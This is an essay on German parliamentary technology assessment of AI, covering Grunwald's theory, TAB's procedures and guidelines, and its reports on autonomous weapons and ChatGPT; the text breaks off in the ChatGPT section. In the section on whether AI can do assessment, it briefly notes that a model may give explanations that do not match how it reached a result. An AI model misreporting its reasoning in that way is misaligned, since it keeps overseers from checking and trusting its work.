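# German technology assessment of AI: Armin Grunwald, KIT-ITAS and the Bundestag's Office of Technology Assessment

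## What technology assessment is and how the Bundestag commissions it

Technology assessment (TA) is research on the possible consequences of a technology, done to inform public debate and decisions. The German term, Technikfolgenabschätzung, contains the word for consequences, *Folgen*. Researchers study the effects that developers intend as well as unplanned ones, which can take decades to appear. Asbestos and the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer worked well for years before anyone saw the damage.

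Germany's main centres for this work are the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe and the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which ITAS runs for the federal parliament. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, heads both. Members of the Bundestag have asked TAB for studies on subjects as different as forestry and nuclear fusion, and increasingly on artificial intelligence (AI).

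### From Washington to Karlsruhe

The US Congress established its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in 1995. German politicians saw it as a model in many respects, according to *About us*, TAB's account of its own history. In 1973 the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), then in opposition, moved to create a similar office at the Bundestag. Agreeing on its form took another sixteen years and two study commissions.

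By 1989 the parties had proposed three designs. The governing coalition of CDU/CSU and the liberal FDP wanted to hire a scientific institution outside parliament. The Social Democrats preferred a unit of about 15 people inside the Bundestag, with its own committee and a board of trustees. The Greens wanted a foundation under members of parliament and outside experts. The coalition passed its design by majority vote in November 1989, although the office now works by consensus among all parties.

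According to the Bundestag's data handbook, *Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag* (2025), parliament chose an outside institution because it wanted close ties to Germany's existing expertise, administrative flexibility and a lower risk of party influence on the work. On 29 August 1990 it signed a contract with the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre for a three-year trial, and in 1993 it made the arrangement permanent. The research centre later merged with the University of Karlsruhe to form the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT).

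KIT is the Bundestag's contractual partner, ITAS is the KIT institute that does the work, and TAB is the office in Berlin. The Bundestag puts the contract out to tender every five years. In June 2023 the responsible committee voted unanimously to keep KIT until 31 August 2028, according to KIT's press release *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2023). TAB then had ten researchers and about €2.6 million a year, which also had to cover outside expert reports and the shares of two partner organisations. The Institute for Futures Studies and Technology Assessment (IZT) contributes mainly to studies of how well infrastructure withstands crises, and VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik works mainly on horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of new technical developments.

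Grunwald has led ITAS since October 1999 and TAB since 2002, and will retire in 2027. These dates come from *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology* (2026), an interview with Grunwald by Giovanni Frigo, who also works at KIT. KIT will appoint a successor, in consultation with the Bundestag committee, to lead TAB for the last part of the present contract. Neither KIT nor the Bundestag may give the head or staff of TAB instructions about their work.

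### How a study comes about

Section 56a of the Bundestag's rules of procedure makes the research committee responsible for technology assessment. Since 2025 its full name has been the Committee on Research, Technology, Space and Technology Assessment. The committee's rapporteur group, which has one member from each parliamentary group and normally meets every month, does most of the preparation.

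Any Bundestag committee or parliamentary group may propose a study. TAB gives an opinion on whether the topic is scientifically feasible and what aims and methods would suit it. The rapporteur group discusses the proposals with TAB and selects topics by consensus. The committee then makes the formal decision and agrees a budget and timetable with the head of TAB.

From here on, TAB is responsible for the content. By its own account, a project team first reviews the research and talks to specialists, partly to find out where scientists disagree and where interest groups clash. The team proposes outside experts or institutes for the central questions, and the committee commissions reports from them. The team evaluates these reports and discusses interim results at workshops in the Bundestag. It often also hears from companies, public authorities, civil society groups or citizens, and it writes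 the final report itself. According to Grunwald, parliament sets the agenda, and the contract guarantees TAB scientific autonomy in working through it.

The politicians in the rapporteur group review the final report, comment on it and recommend, again by consensus, whether the committee should accept it. Once the committee accepts the report, the Bundestag publishes it as an official printed paper, free to all. Specialist committees may take it up, and the full chamber occasionally debates it.

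Grunwald regards the consensus rule as a safeguard because TAB cannot produce socialist or conservative reports when all parliamentary groups must agree on the topics and the finished reports. But the rule also lets a single group keep a topic off the programme, and topics blocked this way leave little trace. TAB's activity report for 2024 and 2025 (TAB 2026) mentions twelve new topics that the rapporteur group had chosen by July 2024, but does not give the number of proposals that failed. Elections can also interrupt the process. After the early election of 2025, the group did not resume its monthly meetings until September.

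### Formats and output

TAB publishes in several formats, and they differ a good deal in depth.

| Format | What it involves | Completed in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full TA project | Research in several phases across disciplines, ending in a long working report with options for action | 8 |
| TA-Kompakt study | A faster study of a narrower question, with a shorter report | 6 |
| Horizon-scanning profile | An overview of an emerging trend, about ten pages long | 18 |

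The eight full projects produced nine working reports, because the study of low-emission steel, cement and chemicals filled two. Seven four-page summaries in German and English accompanied them. TAB also issued six foresight reports on infrastructure systems such as energy, health and water.

In February 2023 the committee gave TAB two months to produce an overview of ChatGPT and similar systems. TAB wrote in its review of that year that the experience was a further reason to offer short studies on urgent subjects, called TA-Kompakt, alongside the long ones.

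TAB's own team, by contrast, picks the subjects of horizon-scanning profiles. For 2023 it drafted 36 topic sketches and developed ten of them, chosen for their place in public debate and the possible need for legislation. A profile describes the state of a development and suggests questions for closer study, so it should not be treated as a completed assessment. This matters particularly for AI, because none of the eight full projects of 2024 and 2025 had AI as its main subject. TAB dealt with it in short studies and profiles while larger projects were still under way.

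### Options instead of recommendations

A TAB report sets out options for action, meaning alternative policies and their likely effects, but does not recommend one, leaving the choice to the Bundestag. A hypothetical report on facial recognition might compare a ban, a licensing scheme and a voluntary code, with the probable costs and conflicts of each.

TAB's statutes require this restraint, and Grunwald and Frigo discuss the reasons for it at length. Grunwald calls the role that of an "honest broker", a term associated with the American political scientist Roger Pielke for an adviser who widens the range of choices instead of arguing for one. In his view, an adviser who announces the single best solution has adopted a "TA knows best" attitude and made a decision that belongs to elected politicians. He compares TA researchers to mapmakers, who draw the roads and mark the hazards but let others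 decide where to travel. Academies of science, he says, often issue recommendations.

An adviser can hold values and still fill this role. Grunwald conceded in 1999 that description and prescription cannot be fully separated, because even choosing terms involves judgements. To address this, TAB undertakes to state and justify its assumptions and value judgements in every study.

He also thinks TA should not stay neutral if a political movement wants to exclude minorities from civil rights or abolish inclusive democracy. In that case, TA would have to oppose the movement. This position is hard to reconcile with a procedure that requires every parliamentary group, whatever its programme, to agree to the reports.

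### The charge of technocracy

Early in the field's history, the sociologist Brian Wynne accused TA of being technocratic, that is, of treating political questions as matters for experts. His is the best-known objection to TA, and scholars in science and technology studies, who prefer to observe technology policy from a distance, repeatedly returned to it. TA had developed inside parliaments, with their funding, and these scholars doubted that anyone in that position could criticise the system they worked in.

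Grunwald's main reply is that TA involves thinking in alternatives. When a technocrat claims that the facts permit only one course, a TA report with several workable options exposes the claim as biased or self-interested. He calls this part of TA subversive. He thinks researchers should explain conflicts between values and leave it to those with a mandate to resolve them. He adds that citizens and stakeholders now take part in all branches of TA.

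This is a good answer to the complaint that experts take over the decision, but a weaker one to the worry about framing, because whoever lays out the options also chooses which ones to include. Grunwald partly concedes this. He says TA must be part of "the system" to have any effect, and that from inside it is difficult and perhaps impossible to question basic convictions such as the goal of unlimited economic growth. Fear of losing money could lead institutes to censor themselves.

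He thinks technology assessors have learned to cope with this danger. The consensus rule protects TAB, and basic funding from the Helmholtz Association, Germany's largest research organisation, lets ITAS choose its own subjects. He recalls several conflicts with members of the Bundestag and with other institute directors at KIT over more than 20 years, and advises colleagues to refuse a doubtful project early instead of hoping to repair it later. This account comes from the head of both institutions, in conversation with a colleague. It is a credible description of the pressures, but it does not establish how often they changed a topic or softened a finding.

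### Can a neutral adviser have any effect?

An adviser who never recommends anything might also be easy to ignore. Grunwald acknowledges the tension between keeping a distance and having influence, but argues that an honest broker can still change things in several ways. Raising a question may be enough. For example, he says TAB's study of a long, widespread power cut had an impact before its results came out. Adding an option also changes how the existing ones look, and makes it harder for a minister to insist that there is no alternative. Finally, TAB gives arguments for and against each option, so it does not present them all as equally good. If a policy does badly on sustainability, for instance, readers will be able to see that.

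Grunwald's case depends on a premise he states openly, that arguments have to count for something in politics. He knows that some people find this too idealistic and calls it a normative conviction, but he insists that arguments do repeatedly sway decisions. His only example is the blackout study, and he does not trace which plans or laws it changed. The study's English version has been downloaded 12,879 times, more than any other English-language TAB publication.

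### What the figures on reach show

Public interest in the office is growing. TAB counted about 50,000 visitors to its website in 2024 and more than 75,000 in 2025, the highest number since it began counting. National newspapers and specialist portals mentioned it more than 100 times over the two years. Each year's 25 most requested publications account for about half of all downloads and page views, and AI and digitalisation are the leading subjects among them. In TAB's ranking for 2023, the ChatGPT report came first with 8,862 downloads, more than twice as many as the next title, and the report on autonomous weapons had 1,859.

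A download shows only that a person or a program fetched a file, and TAB itself notes that usage data cannot show how closely people engage with the content. Raw counts are also unstable over time. KIT-Bibliothek's *Monatsstatistik Januar 2025* (2025) lists 201,296 downloads that month across all publications in the KIT repository, which holds TAB's reports, and its *Monatsstatistik Mai 2026* (2026) lists 668,223. Because downloads more than tripled across the whole university's repository, a jump in TAB's own numbers would be poor evidence of new interest in TAB.

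Parliamentary records come closer to showing whether the reports have influence. For 2023, TAB listed two plenary debates on its reports, six presentations in committees and twelve mentions in Bundestag papers. Specialists outside research policy evidently handle the reports too. According to the Bundestag, the research committee took the lead on 26 reports from 1991 to 2009 and the economics committee on three, while from 2010 to 2016 the economics committee led on ten and the research committee on eight. These figures don't show whether members vote differently after handling a report. Finding that out would require following a particular option from a report into a bill or a budget.

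In the activity report for 2024 and 2025, the two examples closest to such a trail concern subjects far from AI. TAB's work on recycled materials fed into talks between ministries on a national circular economy strategy, and its study of cybersecurity in the food supply led to further discussions with federal and state authorities. Both examples come from TAB itself, and they show that officials heard the findings but not which of the options, if any, they adopted.

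## Conceptual argument: Grunwald's theory and what it says about AI

Grunwald trained as a physicist and wrote software for airport baggage handling before he studied philosophy. His theory of technology assessment (TA) grew out of existing practice, since advisers were assessing technologies for the US Congress before anyone had a theory of how to do it. He thinks a theory of TA is worth having only if it improves the work. As he explained in Grunwald and Frigo, the purpose of TA is to make decisions about technology more reflective, so that people know their alternatives, the likely effects and the values in conflict before they choose.

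### Three dimensions and a chain of ifs

In Grunwald's theory, every assessment has three dimensions. Anticipation means exploring possible consequences before they arise. Inclusion means bringing the people a technology will affect into the assessment, with their knowledge and values. The management of complexity means deciding which of the many possible effects are relevant enough to study.

Inclusion gives the theory its political content. Grunwald imagines a dictator who orders a study to find out which surveillance system opponents could not hack, and receives a careful comparison of side effects. Nobody owns the term TA, so the dictator may use it. But Grunwald expects the TA community to reject the label, because the people under surveillance had no say and nobody could question the aim. He draws on the philosophers John Dewey and Jürgen Habermas, who held that people bearing the indirect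 consequences of an action should share in regulating them. His definition of TA is therefore partly moral, which matters for his later claim that AI cannot do TA.

Assessment results take the form of if/then chains. Suppose a city wants shorter waiting times at its benefits office. If it accepts a certain rate of wrong decisions, and if applicants can appeal to a person, then an automated system may be a reasonable choice. Researchers vouch for the link between the "if" and the "then", but they have no mandate to put the "if" into force, because that is a democratic decision. This reasoning underlies TAB's role as an honest broker.

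Grunwald insists that researchers disclose every "if", because hidden premises lead to misunderstanding and ideology. Scientists, interest groups and citizens can then each criticise the result using what they know. In practice, some of the "ifs" are value choices, such as how many errors are tolerable, but others are factual assumptions, such as how many errors the system will make. A parliament can decide the value choices by vote, but not the factual assumptions, which need evidence.

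### Rational TA and why he dropped the name

In the late 1990s the philosopher Carl Friedrich Gethmann, who directed a TA academy in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, developed "rational TA" with Grunwald, his deputy. They argued that people cannot work out what to do from facts alone, and that they can argue about value claims with reasons instead of only bargaining over them. Gethmann disagreed with the many social scientists of the 1990s who regarded value judgements as subjective and thought, roughly, that researchers should list the value choices for politicians and say no more about them.

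The approach uses three tests from the American philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Cognitive rationality requires well-founded statements, practical rationality requires means that serve the end, and evaluative rationality requires a justified end. The dictator's study could pass the first two tests but would fail the third. Grunwald adds that a justified purpose is not enough in TA, because an AI system built for good reasons can still have ethically or legally unacceptable consequences.

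Grunwald does not expect such arguments to produce universal truths. The participants need some prior agreement, for instance on a shared goal, and their conclusions hold relative to it. The method is of little use without such agreement, and Grunwald considers it an open question which procedures would be legitimate for dealing with unresolvable conflicts.

Grunwald has not used the name "rational TA" for at least ten years. The word "rational" recalled an older faith in planning, attracted suspicions of technocracy and made rival approaches sound irrational. He now also thinks the approach itself underestimated how far disputes about technology mix knowledge and values with hopes and fears about the future.

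### The Collingridge dilemma

TA also faces a problem of timing, called the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, who wrote *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easy to steer early on, when its effects are unknown. By the time they are known, money, effort and habit have made it hard to steer.

Grunwald called the dilemma exaggerated in 2010 and still does. Taken strictly, it would make TA impossible, yet TA institutions do their work. He attributes the exaggeration to the sharp division between early and late. In his view, assessment always falls between the two, and researchers should choose methods that suit the knowledge available.

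| Stage of development | What researchers can know | What TA can do |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Visions and expectations, with little reliable knowledge of effects | Clarify terms, identify what is new and what is at stake |
| Middle | Likely fields of use and possible products | Build scenarios and consider the conditions that policy should set |
| Late | Specific designs and plans | Work with engineers on the design, using systems analysis and ethical reflection |

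Using nanoparticles to keep food fresh is a late-stage question, so an assessment can compare labelling rules or consumer protection measures. Early thinking about synthetic biology can improve the concepts used in the debate, but Grunwald accepts that it can guide political decisions less as the consequences become more speculative.

This answer shows that researchers can do something useful at every stage, but not that knowledge will come while people can still act on it. If a technology spreads and becomes entrenched quickly, the middle stage may offer only a little knowledge and a little control. The survival of TA offices is weak evidence on this point, because an office can publish good reports for decades without changing the course of a technology.

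### Hermeneutic TA and the care robots

Grunwald's method for the early stage came out of the debate on nanotechnology. Some 20 to 25 years ago, members of parliament in Germany and Britain wanted advice on nanotechnology, but almost nobody knew what its effects might be, and there were no data for an ordinary risk assessment. TA researchers turned to the visions that people were already circulating. Over the following years, this work grew into hermeneutic TA, which examines what visions of a future technology mean today and which assumptions they contain, without treating them as forecasts.

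Grunwald's example closest to AI is a 2018 study for the Bundestag by Christoph Kehl on robotics and assistive neurotechnology in nursing care. According to Grunwald, the work led beyond the efficiency of the care system to the question of what society understands by good care and a good life. Anyone who promises that robots will relieve nurses assumes that care divides into tasks, some of which a machine can take over. A forecast of saved working hours cannot settle whether feeding a patient is such a task, or whether the company at mealtimes is part of the care.

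This kind of analysis can correct a debate that has started from the wrong question. But it yields no predictions that events could refute, so it is hard to tell a good interpretation from one that only sounds plausible. Grunwald relies on criticism from people with different knowledge and interests to tell them apart, which again requires time and participants.

Grunwald's largest concession is that TA may be too slow. Faster computing and global competition shorten innovation cycles, but careful analysis and the weighing of alternatives cannot speed up equally. In the worst case, TA would always come too late, and one half of the Collingridge dilemma would hold after all. He says that this is not a prediction and that TA must watch the pace of innovation and of government, but he offers no method for solving the problem. TAB's shorter study formats help somewhat, but they save time by narrowing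 the question.

### Digital determinism and the limits of good design

Grunwald says that if TA always came too late, technological determinism would have won. This is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. He remembers it as a strong position in the 1990s and sees it returning as "digital determinism". He has argued against it so often that he sometimes feels like a travelling preacher.

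Grunwald's objection to technological determinism is largely political. Companies and governments build AI for markets, for security or to compete with one another, and calling the technology unstoppable lets them hide their responsibility. He therefore calls determinism the ideology of the powerful, and on similar grounds he denies that AI itself can dominate anyone.

A belief can suit the powerful and still be true. The German Ethics Council, an independent expert body to which Grunwald then belonged, took a more moderate position in *Humans and Machines* (2023). It contrasted determinism with social constructivism, the view that people design technology for ends that reflect a society's priorities, and concluded that both processes operate at once. Early decisions can bind later ones even after circumstances change. Economic pressure can also make each company unwilling to slow down alone,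 even though it is free in principle to do so. Grunwald's worry about acceleration fits this mixed view better than a flat rejection of determinism, because he fears that society could lose its current ability to steer technology.

Grunwald sees a remnant of determinism in the assumption that good values in a product's design will largely prevent bad effects. Since 1991 the Association of German Engineers has had a guideline on TA that commits engineers to values such as environmental compatibility. Later approaches, including value-sensitive design and privacy by design, build ethical values into a product from the start. Grunwald supports this and wants engineers to have some ethical training, but he doubts the assumption because users find uses for products that no designer foresaw. Social media illustrate a related difficulty. He says hate speech and manipulation spread through them because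 the technology works well.

This is an argument against relying on design alone. Design can still prevent particular harms. For example, a device that never records its owner's location cannot leak it. The Ethics Council recommends privacy and security by design to limit misuse, especially where people have little choice about using a system. Grunwald concludes that someone must also observe how people use a product after its release.

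### The Ethics Council's test of authorship

The Council wrote its opinion after the president of the Bundestag asked in October 2020 for a study of the relationship between humans and machines. Grunwald sat on the working group and contributed his knowledge of technological change and TA. Gethmann stayed on as an external member after leaving the Council, according to the full German text, *Mensch und Maschine* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023).

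The opinion's central question is whether handing a task to a machine expands or diminishes human authorship, the capacity to originate one's own actions. The Council considers authorship the basis of autonomy and responsibility. It applied the question to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration, and distinguished between AI that expands human options, AI that diminishes them and AI that replaces people altogether.

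In medicine, for example, one system can do more than one of these things. Software that finds tumours earlier widens the choice of treatments and frees doctors from routine work, but doctors who rely on it may also lose skills or stop checking its suggestions. Some therapy apps have in effect replaced therapists. These apps can reach people who would otherwise get help too late or not at all, but they lack effective safeguards for quality and privacy.

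Unlike replacement, which is a deliberate choice, diminishment can happen without anyone intending it. The Council points to automation bias, the tendency to trust automated results more readily than human judgement. A program that officials introduced only to support their decisions may gradually end up making them. In Euro Security's *We insist that people continue to have the last word* (2023), a republished KIT statement, Grunwald described this as the Council's particular concern. He also allowed that even delegating a decision completely can serve human autonomy, on the condition that machines must not decide people's fates without expert human control.

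The Council's main safeguard is a person at the end of every technical process who has the power to decide and the duty to take responsibility. The Council also rules out fully replacing people wherever a task depends on a personal encounter. Its chair, Alena Buyx, went further and said that AI must not be used to replace people (German Ethics Council, *Artificial intelligence must not diminish human flourishing*, press release, 2023). The Council's opinion is more permissive than her statement, because it asks for a separate judgement in each field.

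The test has the merit of not depending on the Council's philosophy of mind. The Council holds that software has no reason of its own and cannot act in the full sense. Someone who rejects that view can still ask whether a benefits claimant has more or fewer options once a program handles the claim.

The test is weaker as a guide to hard choices. The Council acknowledges that expanding one group's options may reduce another's, but it gives no rule for weighing one against the other. It asks for special care for vulnerable groups and leaves the choice between criteria of justice to democratic procedures. Timing is a problem here too, because a loss of professional skill may become visible only after years of use. The Council still gave firm advice, including nine recommendations for medicine alone. Grunwald therefore helped write the kind of recommendations that he does not make as head of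 TAB.

### Can AI do technology assessment?

Frigo asked Grunwald whether AI could do TA. Grunwald answered with the example of a person who asks ChatGPT about the consequences of gene editing and receives a presentable text. He thought it would be too easy to reply that only humans can do TA. Instead, he argued that AI can simulate an assessment without carrying one out, and gave four reasons, which differ in strength.

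The first concerns anticipation. Grunwald says AI calculates from past data and can only extend the patterns it finds there, while humans can think without such data or even against them. Forecasting results now count against this as a general claim. AFP's "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future" (October 2026) reports that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. If AI could only extend old trends, people who can think against a trend should have had an advantage.

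But a contest can only score questions whose answers are known by the time it ends. TA often deals with technologies that do not exist yet, and it compares several possible futures, most of which will never happen. Forecasting skill is useful for that work but not sufficient. The remaining part of the premise is a doubt about how well AI can explore unfamiliar possibilities, which the contest did not measure.

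Grunwald's second ground is inclusion, which the Metaculus result does not affect. He argues that the data cannot contain the views of people who have never heard of a technology and had no chance to join the assessment. Better models might weaken part of this argument by predicting more accurately what nurses, for example, would think of a new robot. But in his theory participation also gives people a share in shaping the assessment, which an accurate prediction of their opinions would not do. Inclusion is the most durable of the four premises because it rests more on a view of democracy than on the limits of current software.

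However, Grunwald's example covers fewer cases than his conclusion. It applies to a chatbot that answers alone, and equally to a human expert who writes an assessment alone. It does not cover an AI system that recruited nurses, questioned them and revised its analysis after their objections, because that process would include real people.

His third reason is that AI judges relevance mainly by statistical frequency. Horizon scanning looks for weak signals, which are rare by definition, so a system that favours frequent patterns will miss them. This description of AI is incomplete. The Ethics Council's own summary of machine learning includes reinforcement learning, in which feedback about a goal steers the system, and that feedback need not reward frequency. The practical worry is sounder. In *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (2025), Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues at TAB list a loss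 of diverse perspectives among the risks for their work. But they also report a pilot in which a language model extracted topics for trend analysis from large collections of text. They give no figures on how many weak signals it caught.

Finally, Grunwald objects that AI systems are black boxes. Nobody can trace a result back to the input data, so nobody can check the quality of the process, and for him a traceable process separates TA from its imitation. The Ethics Council agrees that even specialists with access to the code cannot fully follow what a trained system does, although it notes that methods for explaining such systems exist. Grunwald's ITAS colleagues Eppler and Heil (2025) expect the difficulty to last, arguing in *Generative KI für TA* that generative AI keeps developing while its structural risks remain. In slides on the same subject, they list false explanations alongside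 the lack of transparency.

By Grunwald's own account, though, the quality of a TA result lies in the validity of its if/then chains. Readers can examine a written argument, its stated assumptions and its references without knowing how a human brain or an AI system produced them. Opacity is a bigger problem for choices that the text does not show, such as which options a system left out and why. A human team can answer questions about those choices and take responsibility for them, whereas a model may give an explanation that does not match how it reached the result.

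### TAB's rules for its own use of AI

Grunwald welcomes AI as a tool within TA, for instance to improve the evidence or to simulate possible futures. TAB had already begun to work this way. It set up an internal working group in spring 2024 and hired a data scientist in February 2025. It has also tried chatbots for researching new topics and for explaining its results to the public. Riousset and colleagues see possible uses for AI in almost every phase of a study.

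In November 2025, TAB (2025) adopted *Guidelines for the use of generative AI at TAB*, which also cover the reports it commissions from outside experts. Under the guidelines, only humans can be authors, and they are fully responsible for the results. They must check every output against other sources and disclose which tools they used and for what. AI must never be the only source for important content. In a footnote to the English version, TAB discloses that staff revised a machine translation.

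TAB staff may not let AI decide on the merits of expert reports or proposals, because this requires human judgement and responsibility. For now, they also may not use AI tools that log in to personal, password-protected services and carry out tasks there. TAB will review this second ban once the rules on human oversight of such systems are clearer.

These rules put into practice much of what Grunwald says about responsibility and traceability. They fit less well with his first two premises. The uses that TAB considers relevant include creating future scenarios and "personas", invented characters that represent particular groups of people. TAB lists both under idea generation, where they are compatible with his theory, since a persona might help a team notice a group it had forgotten to invite. But a team short of time might treat the persona's answers as the group's views. The guidelines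 contain no specific rule against this, only the general duty to check outputs, and checking a persona properly would mean asking the people it represents.

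## Expert studies for parliament: autonomous weapons, ChatGPT and later reports

TAB's reports on AI draw on published research, workshops and, where time allows, opinions commissioned from outside specialists. TAB does not test AI systems itself, so its evidence on what a weapon can do or how often a chatbot makes mistakes comes from other people's experiments, manufacturers' descriptions or the press. This method is good at bringing law, ethics and engineering together, but it depends on what others had published by the closing date.

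### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In 2017 the Bundestag's research committee asked TAB to study autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without human intervention. TAB researchers Reinhard Grünwald (not Armin Grunwald) and Christoph Kehl, who also wrote the care-robot study, wrote the resulting report, no. 187. *Autonome Waffensysteme* (Grünwald and Kehl 2020) drew on three commissioned opinions. Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud covered the technology, a team from Hamburg's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy covered security and arms control, and two researchers at the Institute for Theology and Peace, also in Hamburg, covered ethics. Most of the work was complete by the end of 2018. TAB published the report in October 2020, with some later events in footnotes and boxes.

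States disagree about how to define autonomous weapons because they expect the definition to determine which weapons a treaty would cover. TAB's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2020), a four-page English summary, shows how widely the definitions can vary. In Immanuel Kant's sense, only a being capable of moral judgement is autonomous, and such a weapon may never exist. Even a landmine could count as autonomous in a purely operational sense, since it explodes under a certain weight without supervision.

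Grünwald and Kehl chose a description between these extremes, in which an autonomous weapon carries out its mission with little or no human control and can respond purposefully to unforeseen events in a complex, changing environment. They thought no existing weapon fully met this description, but several came close. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, searches a defined area for radar signals, locates the source and dives into it. Once switched on, air-defence systems such as Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS can identify, classify and shoot down small, fast targets without further human action.

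Grünwald and Kehl considered it far too crude to assume, as many people do, that a weapon is under control as long as a person triggers the attack, an arrangement known as having a "human in the loop". Someone who approves a target on a screen may not know why the software selected it or who is standing nearby. Many non-governmental organisations and some states therefore call for "meaningful human control". This requires that the operator has adequate information about the attack's aim, context and effects, that a person actively starts it, and that those who planned and carried it out are accountable for the consequences. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgement", arguing that less human involvement can sometimes make an attack faster and more precise.

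The same difficulty affects the German Ethics Council's advice to put a person with the power to decide at the end of every technical process. That person also needs enough information and time to make a real decision.

### Speed as an advantage and a danger

Autonomous weapons appeal to militaries mainly because they need no radio link to a base, so they can operate under water or behind enemy lines, and because they do not have to wait for a human operator to react. They can also be smaller and more agile than crewed vehicles, and many could attack one target together as a swarm. Grünwald and Kehl noted that cheap countermeasures might work well against them, including nets, inflatable decoys and heat sources that mislead sensors.

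Speed also creates the most serious security risk they described. If two states in a crisis rely on weapons that react to each other faster than people can follow, an exchange could escalate automatically into a "flash war" that neither government wanted. Fear of being too slow could also tempt a government to strike first.

Autonomous systems might instead make a crisis safer. Reconnaissance drones could collect and analyse information faster, giving leaders more time to think. Defensive systems might deter an attack, and so could the threat of automatic retaliation, but people might be unable to stop a retaliatory strike triggered by a malfunction.

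The risks are greater where nuclear weapons are involved, because deterrence between nuclear powers depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Autonomous vehicles that could find missile silos and submarines, wait nearby undetected and destroy them on command would threaten that ability. According to TAB's summary, the mere fear that a rival was developing such vehicles could seriously undermine stability.

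Grünwald and Kehl were more doubtful that autonomous weapons would lead to more wars. Governments might use force more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. But this argument is based on drone strikes against opponents with far less military power, and it is much weaker when the other side can retaliate. All of these scenarios show how a disaster could happen, which is enough to justify precautions, but not how likely it is.

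### Three legal tests and the argument from dignity

International humanitarian law limits how armies may use any weapon. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, states developing or buying a new weapon must check during that process whether it would be lawful. Grünwald and Kehl applied three principles.

| Principle | What it requires | Could an autonomous weapon comply? |
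|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only military targets, and spare civilians and soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight | Doubtful for the foreseeable future |
| Proportionality | Do not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the direct military advantage | Doubtful for the foreseeable future |
| Precaution | Choose the means that harms civilians least, and warn them unless there is a strong reason not to | The most likely of the three |

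Grünwald and Kehl accepted that people also misidentify targets and that nobody could expect a machine to be infallible. The doubts about distinction mainly concern judging behaviour and intentions, rather than sensors. Recognising a person with a rifle is not enough to establish that the person is a lawful target. A wounded soldier who wants to surrender, for example, may show it only through a gesture or a few words. Proportionality is harder still, because it means weighing civilian lives against a military advantage without a common unit for comparing them.

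Grünwald and Kehl expected software to lack the necessary knowledge of the world and understanding of human behaviour for the foreseeable future. That forecast, based on the AI of about 2018, has held up less well than the legal tests, which apply however good the software becomes.

Supporters of autonomous weapons also make a humanitarian case. They argue that machines don't get tired, frightened or vengeful, all of which contribute to war crimes, and don't need to shoot early to protect themselves. If these weapons met the legal tests more reliably than soldiers do, banning them could lead to more civilian deaths.

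The argument from human dignity would still apply to such a machine. According to this argument, a person must never be treated as a mere object, which is what happens when a technical process selects someone for death without any human considering their case. Grünwald and Kehl reported that the argument reflects strong moral reservations but depends on many theoretical assumptions, so people dispute how widely it applies. A critic could ask whether killing someone with an artillery shell is any more respectful.

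Another objection is that when a largely independent weapon kills civilians, it may be hard to hold any commander or programmer liable, and perhaps nobody would have the deaths on their conscience. Grünwald and Kehl concluded that in the ethical debate, doubts about the weapons clearly outweighed the arguments for them, but they did not think ethics could settle the question.

### The options for Germany and the decision in Geneva

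The main forum for regulating autonomous weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has had them on its agenda since 2014. Grünwald and Kehl set out several options for Germany. One is to keep working within the convention, where Germany and France had already proposed a political declaration. Decisions there need unanimity, so progress would be slow, and the weapons might spread in the meantime.

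Germany could also join a coalition of willing states outside the convention, as supporters of the ban on anti-personnel mines did. Such a treaty would hardly help if the leading arms producers stayed out, although a less ambitious ban might attract more of them. Germany could also renounce the weapons unilaterally, in a binding and verifiable way, and hope that others would follow. That would be more credible if its research funding and arms exports were consistent with that commitment.

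Any agreement would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but autonomy depends mostly on software, and much of the technology comes from civilian companies. Export controls would have to restrict military uses without blocking civilian ones.

The wording here is less neutral than TAB's rule against recommendations suggests. Grünwald and Kehl called it "advisable" for Germany to stay active in the convention. This advice still has the if/then form that Armin Grunwald describes, because they tied it to Germany's already declared goal of outlawing weapons that take life-and-death decisions away from people. Their conclusion that the world urgently needed to act before it was too late to regulate is closer to a plain recommendation.

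Autonomous weapons can still be regulated, but there are no binding rules. On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to hold more talks and gave themselves two years to suggest rules, but did not commit to adopting any. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (November 2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the result as a compromise under which any suggested rules could be legally binding or optional. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report.

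Grünwald and Kehl had expected small steps from a forum that needs unanimity. The 100 countries could now consider a treaty of their own, but the states opposing binding rules include major arms producers, and the treaty would lose much of its value without them.

### ChatGPT in two months

TAB wrote its overview of ChatGPT, *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht 2023), in two months for a public hearing. Albrecht had no time to commission outside opinions. He reviewed the literature, held two online workshops with TA researchers from ITAS and from other European countries, and used social networks and online media more than TAB usually does. The paper appeared on 21 April 2023 and, with few exceptions, covers information only up to 24 March.

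Albrecht first explains how ChatGPT works. It is based on a neural network, a large set of connected mathematical functions whose adjustable weights are called parameters. The network turns the user's text into numbers, passes them through many layers and calculates a likely next word or part of a word. It repeats this until the answer is complete. The network is a transformer, a type that can process a whole passage at once and relate words that are far apart. GPT-3, the model ChatGPT was developed from, had 175 billion parameters and 96 layers.

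Training has two stages. In the first, the model adjusts its parameters as it learns to continue huge quantities of text from websites, books and Wikipedia. The text isn't labelled to show which sources are reliable. In the second, people write sample answers and rank the model's own. Developers use these rankings to build another model, which they then use to train the first to give answers that people prefer. Some of the workers who labelled disturbing material for a safety filter were in Kenya and earned very little.

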